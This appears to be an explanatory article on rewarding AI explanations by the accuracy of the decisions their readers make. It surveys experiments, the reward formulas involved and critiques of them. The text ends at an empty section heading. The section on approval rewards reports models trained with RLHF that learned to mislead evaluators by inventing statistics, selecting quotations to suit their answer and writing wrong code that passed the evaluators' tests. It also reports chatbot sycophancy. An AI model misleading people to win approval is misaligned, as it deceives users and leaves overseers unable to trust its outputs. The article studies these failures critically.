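# Rewarding explanations by their effect on recipients' decision accuracy

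## What it means to score an explanation by the decisions it produces

AI systems often attach an explanation to an answer, and a person or another program reads it before deciding what to do. Developers usually train systems to write these explanations using ratings of how clear, helpful or convincing they are. An alternative is to score an explanation by the decision its reader makes. The reader makes a decision on a question whose correct answer is already recorded, and the explanation gets a high score if the decision is correct.

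Suppose a tenant asks an AI system whether her lease lets her keep a dog. The system says yes and gives three sentences of reasons, and she has to judge whether that answer is right. The model that writes the reasons is the *explainer*, and the tenant is the *recipient*. The *ground truth* is what the lease permits, according to someone who has read all of it. If her judgement matches the ground truth, the explainer receives a *reward* of 1, and otherwise 0. This reward is used to train the explainer. Developers need many leases with known answers, and they keep some out of training to measure accuracy afterwards. These *held-out items* show whether what the explainer learned also works on leases that weren't used in training. The recipient can also be a model, called a *student model*, which lets developers score explanations without people.

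A signal built this way is a *decision-accuracy reward*, and one built from ratings is an *approval reward*. The two can differ if, for example, the tenant gives a high rating whenever an explanation convinces her.

| The AI's answer | The tenant's decision | Approval reward | Decision-accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | High | 1 |
| Right | Rejects it | Low | 0 |
| Wrong | Accepts it | High | 0 |
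| Wrong | Rejects it | Low | 1 |

The two rewards give the same score when the AI is right and opposite scores when it is wrong. When it is wrong, the explainer does best on decision accuracy by writing an explanation that lets the tenant see the mistake. Decision accuracy also differs from the AI's own accuracy, since a correct answer scores 0 if its explanation leads the tenant to reject it.

### How a reward changes the explainer

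In reinforcement learning nobody shows the model an ideal explanation to copy. The model writes one, receives a number, and the training algorithm adjusts its internal weights so that choices of words that led to higher numbers become more likely. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, who trained explanations on recorded human decisions, give a compact notation for the loop. The explainer, a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, reads an item $x$ and writes an explanation $e$. A recipient sees both and takes an action $a$. The ground truth is $y$, and the utility $U(a,y)$ is 1 if $a=y$ and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the weights that maximise

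$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P_H(\cdot\mid x,e)}\big[U(a,y)\big],$$

where $P_H$ describes how people in the target population decide after reading $e$. In words, this is the share of correct decisions, averaged over items, over the explanations the model might write and over the people who might read them.

A raw share of correct decisions is a poor guide to how good one explanation was, because some items are easy whatever anyone writes about them. Group-relative training deals with this by having the explainer write several explanations of the same item and scoring them against each other. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ for a group of $G$ explanations, each explanation gets an advantage

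$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\mu(r)}{\sigma(r)},$$

its distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation. Shu and colleagues used groups of eight. Suppose ten recipients read each of eight explanations of the dog question. Seven of the ten decide correctly after reading one explanation, three after reading another, and five after reading each of the remaining six. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the best explanation gets +2, the worst gets −2 and the rest get 0. The algorithm makes text like the best one more likely and text like the worst one less likely. If all eight had left recipients equally accurate, every advantage would be zero and the explainer would learn nothing from that item. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which discourages degenerate text that happens to score well.

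### Three things a recipient can be scored on

"Accuracy" needs an object, and the literature uses at least three.

The reward described so far depends on whether the tenant is right about the world, for example about whether the lease allows a dog. A different measure, *simulatability*, is how accurately she can predict what the AI would say about this lease or another, whether or not the AI is right. It has its own body of experiments. The two measures diverge once the AI makes mistakes. A tenant who understands that the system misreads pet clauses will correctly predict that it says "yes" when the true answer is "no", and will know not to follow it. Someone who cannot predict the system at all may still get the lease right by reading it.

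The remaining target is what she can do later without help, for instance when she signs a different lease next year. An explanation that only gives her the right verdict would score well on today's decision but leave her no better at reading leases. People's own impressions of how much they have learned are a weak guide too. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites education research in which students preferred passive instruction and thought they had learned more from it, although tests showed they had learned more from active instruction that demanded more of them.

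In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether simulatability is a convenient substitute for decision accuracy. They ran two online experiments with the same 24 pictures of food but different questions. In one, 183 participants saw the true fat content of each plate and had to predict whether a simulated AI would put it above a given percentage. In the other, 102 participants had to judge the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The AI was right 75% of the time in both experiments. Its explanations were either "inductive", showing four similar plates, or "deductive", listing the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

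When the task was to predict the AI, participants were 64% accurate with either style, and 62% said they would rather work with the inductive AI. When the task was to judge the food, 63% preferred the deductive AI, and accuracy differed between the styles on items where the AI was wrong. Results from the prediction task were therefore misleading about which style people would prefer and didn't show which would help them judge the food. The researchers attribute this to attention, because predicting the AI requires studying its explanation, while someone judging food can skim the explanation and follow the advice.

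### Ratings that failed to predict decisions

The food-judging experiment is also one of the clearest demonstrations that people can make worse decisions with the explanations they rate higher. Of the 102 participants, 18 worked without an AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, each seeing inductive explanations half the time and deductive ones the other half. Those 65 trusted the AI more when it gave deductive explanations (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 68% found the deductive version more helpful. Yet when the AI's recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with inductive explanations and only 48% of the time with deductive ones. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report the same main results.

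A decision-accuracy reward would have helped less here than the 15-point gap suggests. When the AI was right, the deductive style was slightly ahead, 81% to 78%, a difference well within noise. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the items, overall accuracy works out to about 74% for inductive explanations and 73% for deductive ones. A reward averaged over all items would therefore have been nearly the same for both styles. Unlike the ratings, though, it would not have favoured the deductive style, which hid the AI's mistakes.

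In the 2021 study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos kept the explanations constant and varied how people saw them. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, again 75% accurate, offered suggestions with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately, while others first had to commit to their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click to ask for the AI's. These three designs are called "cognitive forcing functions" and are meant to make people think first.

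Overall accuracy was nearly the same with forcing (33%) as without it (35%), compared with 17% for people with no AI. The task was hard, and random guessing would have been right about 1% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately found the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 27% under the forcing designs and 49% with no AI. On those questions, trusting the AI and liking it both correlated negatively with accuracy.

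Average trust and preference did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and the simple ones, so across the whole sample only the correlations support that last result. The evidence is stronger among participants who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought. They trusted the forcing designs significantly less (3.56 against 3.89) and liked them significantly less (3.44 against 3.75), yet their rate of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. The study is evidence against using ratings to measure how much help people get in deciding, but it cannot show developers how to write a better explanation, because the wording of the explanation never changed.

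Another worry is that an explanation may have no effect. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had 300 participants make 50 decisions each. Half judged from census data whether a person had a high income, and half judged whether a criminal defendant had gone on to reoffend, using records from COMPAS, a risk-scoring system in American courts. Within each half, one group had no AI, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation, which was a short if-then rule sufficient to determine the model's output for that case.

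On the census data, participants with either kind of AI help were more accurate than those without AI, but adding the explanation to the prediction made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the COMPAS data, the three groups did not differ significantly. Explanations did not make people better at spotting the AI's errors. Only 14 of the 200 participants with AI help were more accurate than the AI, 4 with explanations and 10 without. This type of explanation had done well on other measures in an earlier study that Alufaisan and colleagues cite, where people given such rules predicted the model's outputs faster and more accurately and strongly preferred them.

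With 50 people per group, the experiment could detect a medium-sized effect but might have missed a small one. The food-judging experiment did find a significant difference, with people right 74% of the time when given explanations and 68% when given only recommendations. If Alufaisan and colleagues had compared people given explanations only with people given no AI help, they would have credited the explanations with a gain on the census data that came from the predictions. A reward for explanations can be wrong in the same way unless its design separates the effect of the text from the effect of the answer that comes with it.

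### What happens when approval is the reward

The explanations in all these experiments were fixed. Training adds a danger, because an explainer optimised for ratings will learn whatever raises them, including ways to exploit the raters' weaknesses. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers fit a *reward model* to imitate those judgements. They then train the model using the reward model's scores, because asking people every time would cost too much.

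The best-known test with human readers, now mostly of historical interest, is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They trained two small models of about seven billion parameters. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests of the code, which matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's.

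They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students, paid them more for correct verdicts, and had them judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Readers had the story and three minutes. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Across the three set-ups the models' correctness barely improved, while the verdicts changed a good deal:

| Set-up | Change in how often people judged the output correct | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
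|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate is one minus decision accuracy. In the task-specific set-up, readers' accuracy fell from 57% to under 42%, worse than a coin toss. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's code, so the evaluators were not making less effort. The trained story model made up statistics, selected quotations that supported its answer and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the untrained one had sometimes argued for one answer and then concluded with the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was wrong but passed the evaluators'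 own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, correctness rose, and the model's remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

They presented this as the unintended result of ordinary practice. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, disputes that the practice was ordinary. The critics went through the code and found that during training the story model saw only about the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of stories that averaged about 5,000. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw no story at all. In those cases the story model could not know the answer and the reward models could not check it, so training could only make the arguments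 sound more convincing. In the critics' reproduction, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The programming set-up was less affected, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the general story set-up with a newer model, Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave both the model and its judge the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and had no human evaluators.

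According to the critics, the original researchers replied that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluation involves truncated and incomplete information and judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. This is a fair defence of limiting the judge, since people who rate long answers often have not read the source. It is a weaker defence of limiting the model, which would normally have the document, and the critics point out that the paper mentions neither restriction. The human measurements still stand, since nobody has challenged what readers did with the outputs they were given. They show that training for approval can make recipients less accurate when the judge cannot check the answer, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in a well-built pipeline. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how flawed rewards can tip a model into a different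 style of behaviour, cites the 9.4-point rise in approval and 1.8-point fall in correctness as a real-world demonstration, though the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect.

Nobody seems to have repeated the human study on newer models. The closest later result is in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which found that after RLHF more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, while misleading language became more common. On questions about politics, for example, weasel words rose by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. The paper measured satisfaction and wording but did not test whether readers made worse decisions.

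The critics share the general worry about approval, and say it has already come true in products whose makers optimised for feedback from users rather than from hired annotators. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from a released product of *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o validated a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

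## The reward as a decision problem, and extra weight on AI mistakes

A reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one treats every mistake as equally bad, but the tenant may not see them that way. She could lose her flat if she trusts a wrong "yes", whereas rejecting a correct one means giving up a dog she could have kept. Decision theory lets developers build such differences into the reward. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines a decision task using four elements: the actions open to the recipient, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case, and a utility function that assigns a number to each combination of action and state.

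The training objective $J(\theta)$ averages the utility $U(a,y)$ over items, explanations and recipients, and it works in the same way whatever numbers $U$ assigns.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman give the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores a fixed $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If the doctor puts the probability of disease at $q$, a biopsy scores $q$ on average, so she should order one whenever $q$ is above $\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2. An explanation that raises her estimate from 30% to 60% earns nothing extra, because she would have ordered the biopsy anyway. One that raises it from 15% to 25% changes her decision, and it earns more if the patient has the disease.

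### How much an explanation could add

Before training, developers can estimate how much room there is for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman compare two ideal decision-makers who know all the relevant probabilities. One sees every feature of each case, and the other has to make the same choice in every case. The gap between their average scores is the most that someone who already does as well as the second could gain by making better use of those features. On a set of chest X-rays, with $\epsilon$ at 0.5, the gap was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the lower score.

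They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the AI's prediction, because the explanation is computed from those two things. The proof doesn't cover recipients who lack some of the features. For example, a tenant who has never seen her lease would learn something from a quotation of its pet clause. When recipients already have all the information, an explanation can help only because they have limited time, attention or skill. A developer therefore can't calculate its value from the text alone and has to observe or model how readers use it.

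The *behavioural value* of an explanation is the average utility of the decisions people make when they see the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation, minus the average utility when they see only the case and the prediction. Guo, Ustun and Hullman recalculated it for two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, with a 95% interval of 3 to 10. Much of the benefit may therefore have had little to do with what the highlights conveyed. A reward measured only against "no explanation" would still have included that benefit, so a meaningless explanation is a useful second baseline.

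In the other experiment, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, the effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. This was predictable, because the explanations contained almost no information that people hadn't already used in their unaided judgements.

### Rewarding accuracy or rewarding the gain

Suppose 70% of tenants decide correctly about one lease after reading an explanation, and 70% would have done so from the AI's answer alone. On a harder lease, the figures are 40% and 20%. Raw accuracy gives the first explanation the higher score, 0.7 against 0.4. The gain over the AI's answer alone is 0 for the first explanation and 0.2 for the second, which better reflects how much each one helped.

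Subtracting the baseline matters a great deal for evaluation but less than one might expect for training. Group-relative training compares explanations of the same item, which all share one baseline. Subtracting it lowers every reward and the group's mean by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. More generally, a baseline that depends only on the item can't change which explanation is best for that item. It can still reduce noise in algorithms that compare rewards across items, and it matters if developers divide by it, require a minimum gain over it or use it to choose training items.

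If $q$ is the probability that a reader decides correctly, the plain reward is $q$ and the logarithmic reward is $\log q$. Shu and colleagues use a version of the logarithmic reward, $\max(1+\log q,\,-5)$. Raising $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.12 to this reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69, although both changes add 0.1 to accuracy. Explanations that lead nearly every reader to the wrong answer score worst. For a given item, the logarithm keeps explanations in the same order, but across items it can favour a less accurate explainer. An explainer that leaves 50% of readers correct on every item averages 0.31. One that leaves 90% correct on half the items and 20% correct on the rest averages 0.14, even though its overall accuracy is higher, at 55%.

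The logarithm can also score recipients who state how sure they are. Their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer. On a question with two possible answers, someone who gives the wrong one 99% probability scores $\log 0.01$, or −4.6, while someone who gives it 60% scores −0.9. Plain accuracy would score both 0. The logarithmic score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that people get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

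### ComplLLM: paying for what a recommendation missed

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model on the gain over an existing recommendation. In one of their tasks, a vision model estimates from an X-ray whether a patient has a heart problem, and a doctor also has the radiologist's written report. The language model reads both the report and the estimate and picks out "signals", short findings such as fluid around the lungs, that the estimate seems to have missed. The value of the signals $s$ given a recommendation $z$ is

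$$V=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat U(s,z,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat U(z,y)\big],$$

where $\hat U$ is the utility of the best decision anyone could make from that information, knowing how it relates to the outcome $y$.

To estimate this, Guo and colleagues have a model list the findings in every report and mark which reports contain each one. They drop findings too rare to give a stable estimate. A regression then predicts the outcome from the findings and the recommendation. For each training case, they look for the smallest set of findings that improves the decision most. The language model learns to copy these sets before reinforcement learning begins.

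In the second stage, the model earns 1 point for staying silent when no finding would help. When a finding would help, it earns the fraction of the available gain that its signals achieve, provided the report contains them. Otherwise it earns 0. If utility is accuracy, signals can help only when the recommendation alone would have led to a wrong decision. So when recommendations are usually right, a model that raises doubts about every case earns nothing on most of them. A model that always stays silent still earns most of the points, so this reward, too, gives little weight to rare mistakes.

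The human test used a different task. Guo and colleagues asked 232 people to judge whether the last reply in a conversation with a chatbot was toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation, which was the label from one demographic group of annotators. The majority label from all annotators served as the ground truth. Accuracy was 49.8% with the recommendation alone and 60.9% with ComplLLM's signals added, each accompanied by an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. A direct prediction from another trained model did not help (48.2%), even though it carried at least as much information about the answer. Signals from a method that ignored the recommendation did not help either (48.0%).

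An 11-point gain is large for this field, but people started with low accuracy. The recommendation alone was right on 84.7% of the dataset, so if the conversations in the study were typical, people would have done far better by copying the recommendation than by using the signals. In the regression, the best attainable accuracy with signals was 87.8%, only about 3 points above the recommendation. People in the study gained more than the theory allows for an ideal user because they started with such low accuracy. The study is good evidence that specific findings can help people who are ignoring good advice, but it doesn't show that the findings can help people improve on that advice.

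Two doctors who reviewed the heart cases found the signals mostly sensible, though one noticed that ComplLLM had missed a patient's history of heart problems. The filter for rare findings may also cause omissions. Guo and colleagues checked what the dropped findings would have added and found no clear gain on any of three datasets. But they averaged over all cases, so a finding that matters for very few patients would hardly affect the result.

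### How equal weighting can pick the worse explanation

Developers can also correct directly for the rarity of AI mistakes by giving extra weight to items the AI gets wrong. In an invented example, an AI is right on 90% of yes/no items. Style A explanations lead people to accept every answer. Style B leads them to accept 98% of right answers and reject half of the wrong ones. A third style, "suspicious B", also leads them to reject half of the wrong answers, but they accept only 92% of the right ones.

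| Style | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy in deployment | Score if right and wrong cases count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 98% | 50% | 93.2% | 74% |
| Suspicious B | 92% | 50% | 87.8% | 71% |

Style B is better than A on both measures. Suspicious B makes people less accurate than A does, yet scores 21 points higher when the two kinds of case count equally. To find where the balance tips, let $p$ be the AI's accuracy, $f$ the share of right answers that people reject and $c$ the share of wrong answers that they catch. Deployed accuracy is

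$$p(1-f)+(1-p)c.$$

Style A scores $p$. The alternative beats it only if $(1-p)c>pf$, or

$$f<\frac{(1-p)\,c}{p}=\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.9}\approx5.6\%.$$

If an AI is right 90% of the time and an explanation helps people catch half of its mistakes but makes them reject more than 5.6% of its right answers, they would be more accurate accepting everything. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to 0.5%. Under equal weighting the condition is $f<c$, so a style that helped people catch half of the mistakes but made them reject 40% of right answers would still beat A, although deployed accuracy would fall to 59% for the AI that is right 90% of the time.

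*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested support for people reporting illegal content, who had to choose the legal provision it broke. On items where the AI was wrong, "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against the options, raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over conventional explanations. By the same calculation, with an AI that was right 90% of the time, a drop of just over 3 points on items where the AI was right would cancel that gain. People were also much more often correct when the AI's wrong suggestion was outside the scope of the case than when it was a near miss. A reward that gives equal credit for every exposed mistake will partly reward pointing out errors that people would have noticed anyway, which is a good reason to subtract the baseline when scoring explanations.

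A single accuracy figure can hide the same imbalance when the recipient is a model. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether a computer-using agent has completed its task, and found that most accepted almost everything, including failures. On its harder test set, one of the stricter judges was right 63.0% of the time. It recognised 77.3% of the failures but only 30.2% of the successes, and the average of the two was 53.8%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

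### Is blind agreement a success?

Suppose an AI is right a fraction $p$ of the time, and an explanation makes people $d$ percentage points more likely to accept any answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy rises by $pd$ because they accept more right answers and falls by $(1-p)d$ because they accept more wrong ones, for a net change of $(2p-1)d$. If the AI is right 90% of the time, ten points of extra agreement add eight points of accuracy. An unweighted decision-accuracy reward therefore rewards persuasion whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Giving the AI's right and wrong answers equal total weight removes this incentive, because the gain and the loss cancel.

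*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats such agreement as a failure. It calls accepting wrong advice "over-reliance" and rejecting right advice "under-reliance", and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Someone who always follows an accurate system will do well but is merely complying. This criticism is strange if the only aim is to get the current items right, since it is sensible to defer to a better judge. It is stronger when the person is there to check the AI, because someone who always agrees can't catch its mistakes and will go on agreeing if it gets worse.

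In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested explanations written by a language model. They had 320 people each make 20 judgements about either a person's income or whether a student would pass a class. All of them saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70–75% of the time. A quarter saw only the predictions, while the others also read neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations, which appeared word by word to discourage skimming. Participants learned the correct answer after each decision.

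Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it. Explanations did change how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). People agreed with it significantly more often after neutral explanations than after predictions alone. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people did not find them convincing.

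Marusich and colleagues then split the trials by whether the AI was right. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition, most clearly when they saw no explanation. Explanations raised agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as agreement with right ones, which helps explain why the extra reliance did not make people more accurate. About 30% of people who saw only predictions and 31% of those who saw neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive conditions, but these differences were not significant. The researchers had not planned the split, and each condition had only 80 people, so the results are a better reason to report the two kinds of trial separately than to draw firm conclusions about persuasion.

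Paying readers for accuracy doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters without AI help were right 67.3% of the time for normal pay and 68.9% with an accuracy bonus, a difference well within noise. Among raters with AI help, the bonus did not significantly raise accuracy or reduce over-reliance.

### When mistakes deserve extra weight

One good reason for extra weight is that some mistakes do more harm than others. If accepting a wrong answer does $w$ times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even condition becomes $f<w(1-p)c/p$. Suspicious B, which makes people reject 8% of right answers, is then better than style A when $w$ is above 1.44. A hospital or a bank could easily justify a weight that high. Equal weighting in the example amounts to $w=9$, which comes from the AI's accuracy and not from how much harm each mistake does.

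False alarms can be expensive too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI trained a model that reviews code and comments on possible bugs. They want comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

Suppose a real bug does 10 units of harm if nobody finds it, checking a comment adds 1 unit, and a false alarm adds another 2. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 25% chance of being correct. For a bug that does only 3 units of harm, the threshold is 60%. OpenAI's team accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, which is encouraging, although a change doesn't prove that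 the comment was right.

The other, practical reason for extra weight is that if mistakes are rare, a model can earn nearly all of the reward without learning to find them. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model that solved mathematics problems and criticised its own work flagged only 4% of its answers as wrong when 27% were. Rewarding accurate critiques raised the share of wrong steps it identified from 31.6% to 57.3%. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) tested extra weight more directly, on models trained to label sentences and answers as correct or incorrect. The models were worse at finding errors after reinforcement learning on correctness alone than after supervised training. Of the three reward schemes tested, only one consistently beat the supervised model, and it included a bonus for catching incorrect items and a penalty for missing them.

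### Rewarding critiques for the errors they help fix

A critique explains what is wrong with an answer, and its recipient can be the model that gave the answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a critic to write such critiques for programming problems, telling it to analyse the attempt, suggest improvements and give a verdict without supplying the solution. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of rewarding a critic on school mathematics problems. In each case a fixed model answered, read the critique and answered again.

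| First answer | Revised answer | Reward for final accuracy | Reward for gain | Reward with extra weight on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards produced cautious critics, which helped the other model keep its right answers but did little to correct its wrong ones. As expected, both rewards failed in the same way, because the first answer is fixed before the critic writes anything, so subtracting its score only subtracts a baseline. The third reward makes fixing a wrong answer worth five times as much as preserving a right one. It produced more corrections, but the critics also led the model to abandon too many right answers, and final accuracy was again disappointing.

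Xi and colleagues found that under each of the three rewards, the critics became better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. They addressed this by training judgement first. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 for correctly saying whether the original answer is right, regardless of the revision. The second stage keeps this reward, adds one for a correct revision, and penalises drift from the first-stage model. They report gains for a seven-billion-parameter model of 9.02% on tasks like those used in training and 5.70% on others. This suggests that a developer who wants more errors found should try rewarding correct judgements of both right and wrong answers before raising the weight on mistakes.

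### What the extra weight costs

Extra weight on AI mistakes also makes the reward noisier. Suppose a developer in the earlier example collects 1,000 independent decisions per style, 900 on right answers and 100 on wrong ones. B and suspicious B differ by 5.4 points in deployed accuracy, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the harm from suspicious B would be obvious. On the equally weighted score they differ by 3 points, with a standard error of about 3.6 because half of the score now depends on only 100 decisions, so the developer could not reliably detect the needless distrust. Equal weighting does make it easier to see that recipients catch more mistakes with B than with A. It is therefore useful for finding explanations that expose errors, but not for judging whether those explanations do harm elsewhere.

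In group-relative training, the weight may also have no effect. If the AI's answer is fixed before the explainer writes, all the explanations in a group concern the same answer and get the same weight. Multiplying their rewards by nine also multiplies their standard deviation by nine, so dividing by the standard deviation to compute the advantages cancels the weight. The developer has to apply the weight after that division or leave the division out, as Guo and colleagues do in ComplLLM.

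Showing the explainer more items on which the AI is wrong would also work, but it can distort the human data. People who see the AI be wrong half the time will learn to distrust it, and their decisions will no longer resemble those of people using a system that is right 90% of the time. In code review, Trębacz and colleagues treat training and use by programmers separately. They let automated checks be over-sensitive during training to catch as many errors as possible, and they train a separate reviewer whose comments programmers read.

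## Student models that learn to predict the model being explained

Simulatability, or how well a recipient can predict the AI, is much easier to measure than decision accuracy because it needs no ground truth. Anyone can run the AI on a new lease and record its answer. Researchers have also gone further in training explainers on simulatability than on decision accuracy.

### Taking the explanation away before the test

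Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) treat explanations as teaching material in *Evaluating Explanations*. They imagine a university applicant who studies past applications and their outcomes to work out what the admissions committee wants. Useful comments from the committee on those decisions should help her predict its future decisions better, but a comment such as "we received far too many applications" wouldn't.

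In their framework the model being explained is the *teacher*. For an AI that reads leases, the procedure would be:

1. Run the teacher on a set of leases and record its verdicts, right or wrong.
2. Train a student model to reproduce those verdicts from the leases alone.
3. Train an identical student on the same leases and verdicts, plus the teacher's explanation of each verdict.
4. Give both students new leases with no explanations, and count how often each one matches the teacher.

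If $f_T(x)$ is the teacher's output on item $x$ and $f_S(x)$ is the student's, the *simulation accuracy* is

$$A(f_S,f_T)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x)=f_T(x)\}\big],$$

the share of new items on which they agree. The explanations are worth the difference

$$A(f_{S,\hat E},f_T)-A(f_{S,\hat D},f_T),$$

where $\hat D$ is the training data without explanations and $\hat E$ is the same data with them. The correct answer $y$ appears in neither formula.

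Step 4 withholds the explanations to prevent *answer leakage*, which happens when an explanation raises accuracy by giving away the answer instead of helping the recipient work it out. Suppose the teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the explanations are highlighted words. An explainer could highlight the first word of every review the teacher labels positive and the second word of every review it labels negative. Anyone who knew this code could get the label from the highlight without learning anything about how the teacher classifies reviews. The code doesn't help in Pruthi and colleagues' design, because the student already has the teacher's labels during training and sees no highlights during the test.

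One remaining loophole is that an explanation could in principle transmit all of the teacher's internal weights for the student to copy. Pruthi and colleagues close it by allowing only formats that people can read and by using several students built differently from the teacher.

Their main experiment used a teacher that classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Seven existing methods each picked out the 10% of words that mattered most to its verdict. One way for a student to learn from these highlights is to adjust its *attention*, the weights that determine how much it draws on each word, to match them. Some of the results for one such student were:

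| Words highlighted during training | Agreement with teacher, 1,000 reviews | Agreement with teacher, 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| A code that gives away the verdict | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| LIME, which tests the effect of removing words | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Integrated gradients, which add up the model's sensitivity to each word | 92.6% | 93.6% |
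| The teacher's own attention | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The code made this student worse, as intended. The protection against such a code was less clear with a weaker student, which was trained to predict the highlights as an extra task. After 4,000 reviews, it agreed with the teacher 71.1% of the time without highlights, 75.8% with random ones and 77.4% with the code. Pruthi and colleagues did not count either gain as statistically significant, but the same student reached only 77.1% with LIME's highlights, slightly less than with the code. Some of the benefit credited to an explanation may therefore come from the extra task.

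The measured value of an explanation also depends on the student and on how much data it trains on. On a question-answering task, explanations improved a student's score by 7.9 points with 250 training examples, by 2.9 points with 4,000 and not at all with 16,000. Rankings of the seven methods agreed only moderately across kinds of student (average correlation 0.52). A small trial with people found no significant differences between the methods it compared.

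### Correcting for leakage when the explanation stays

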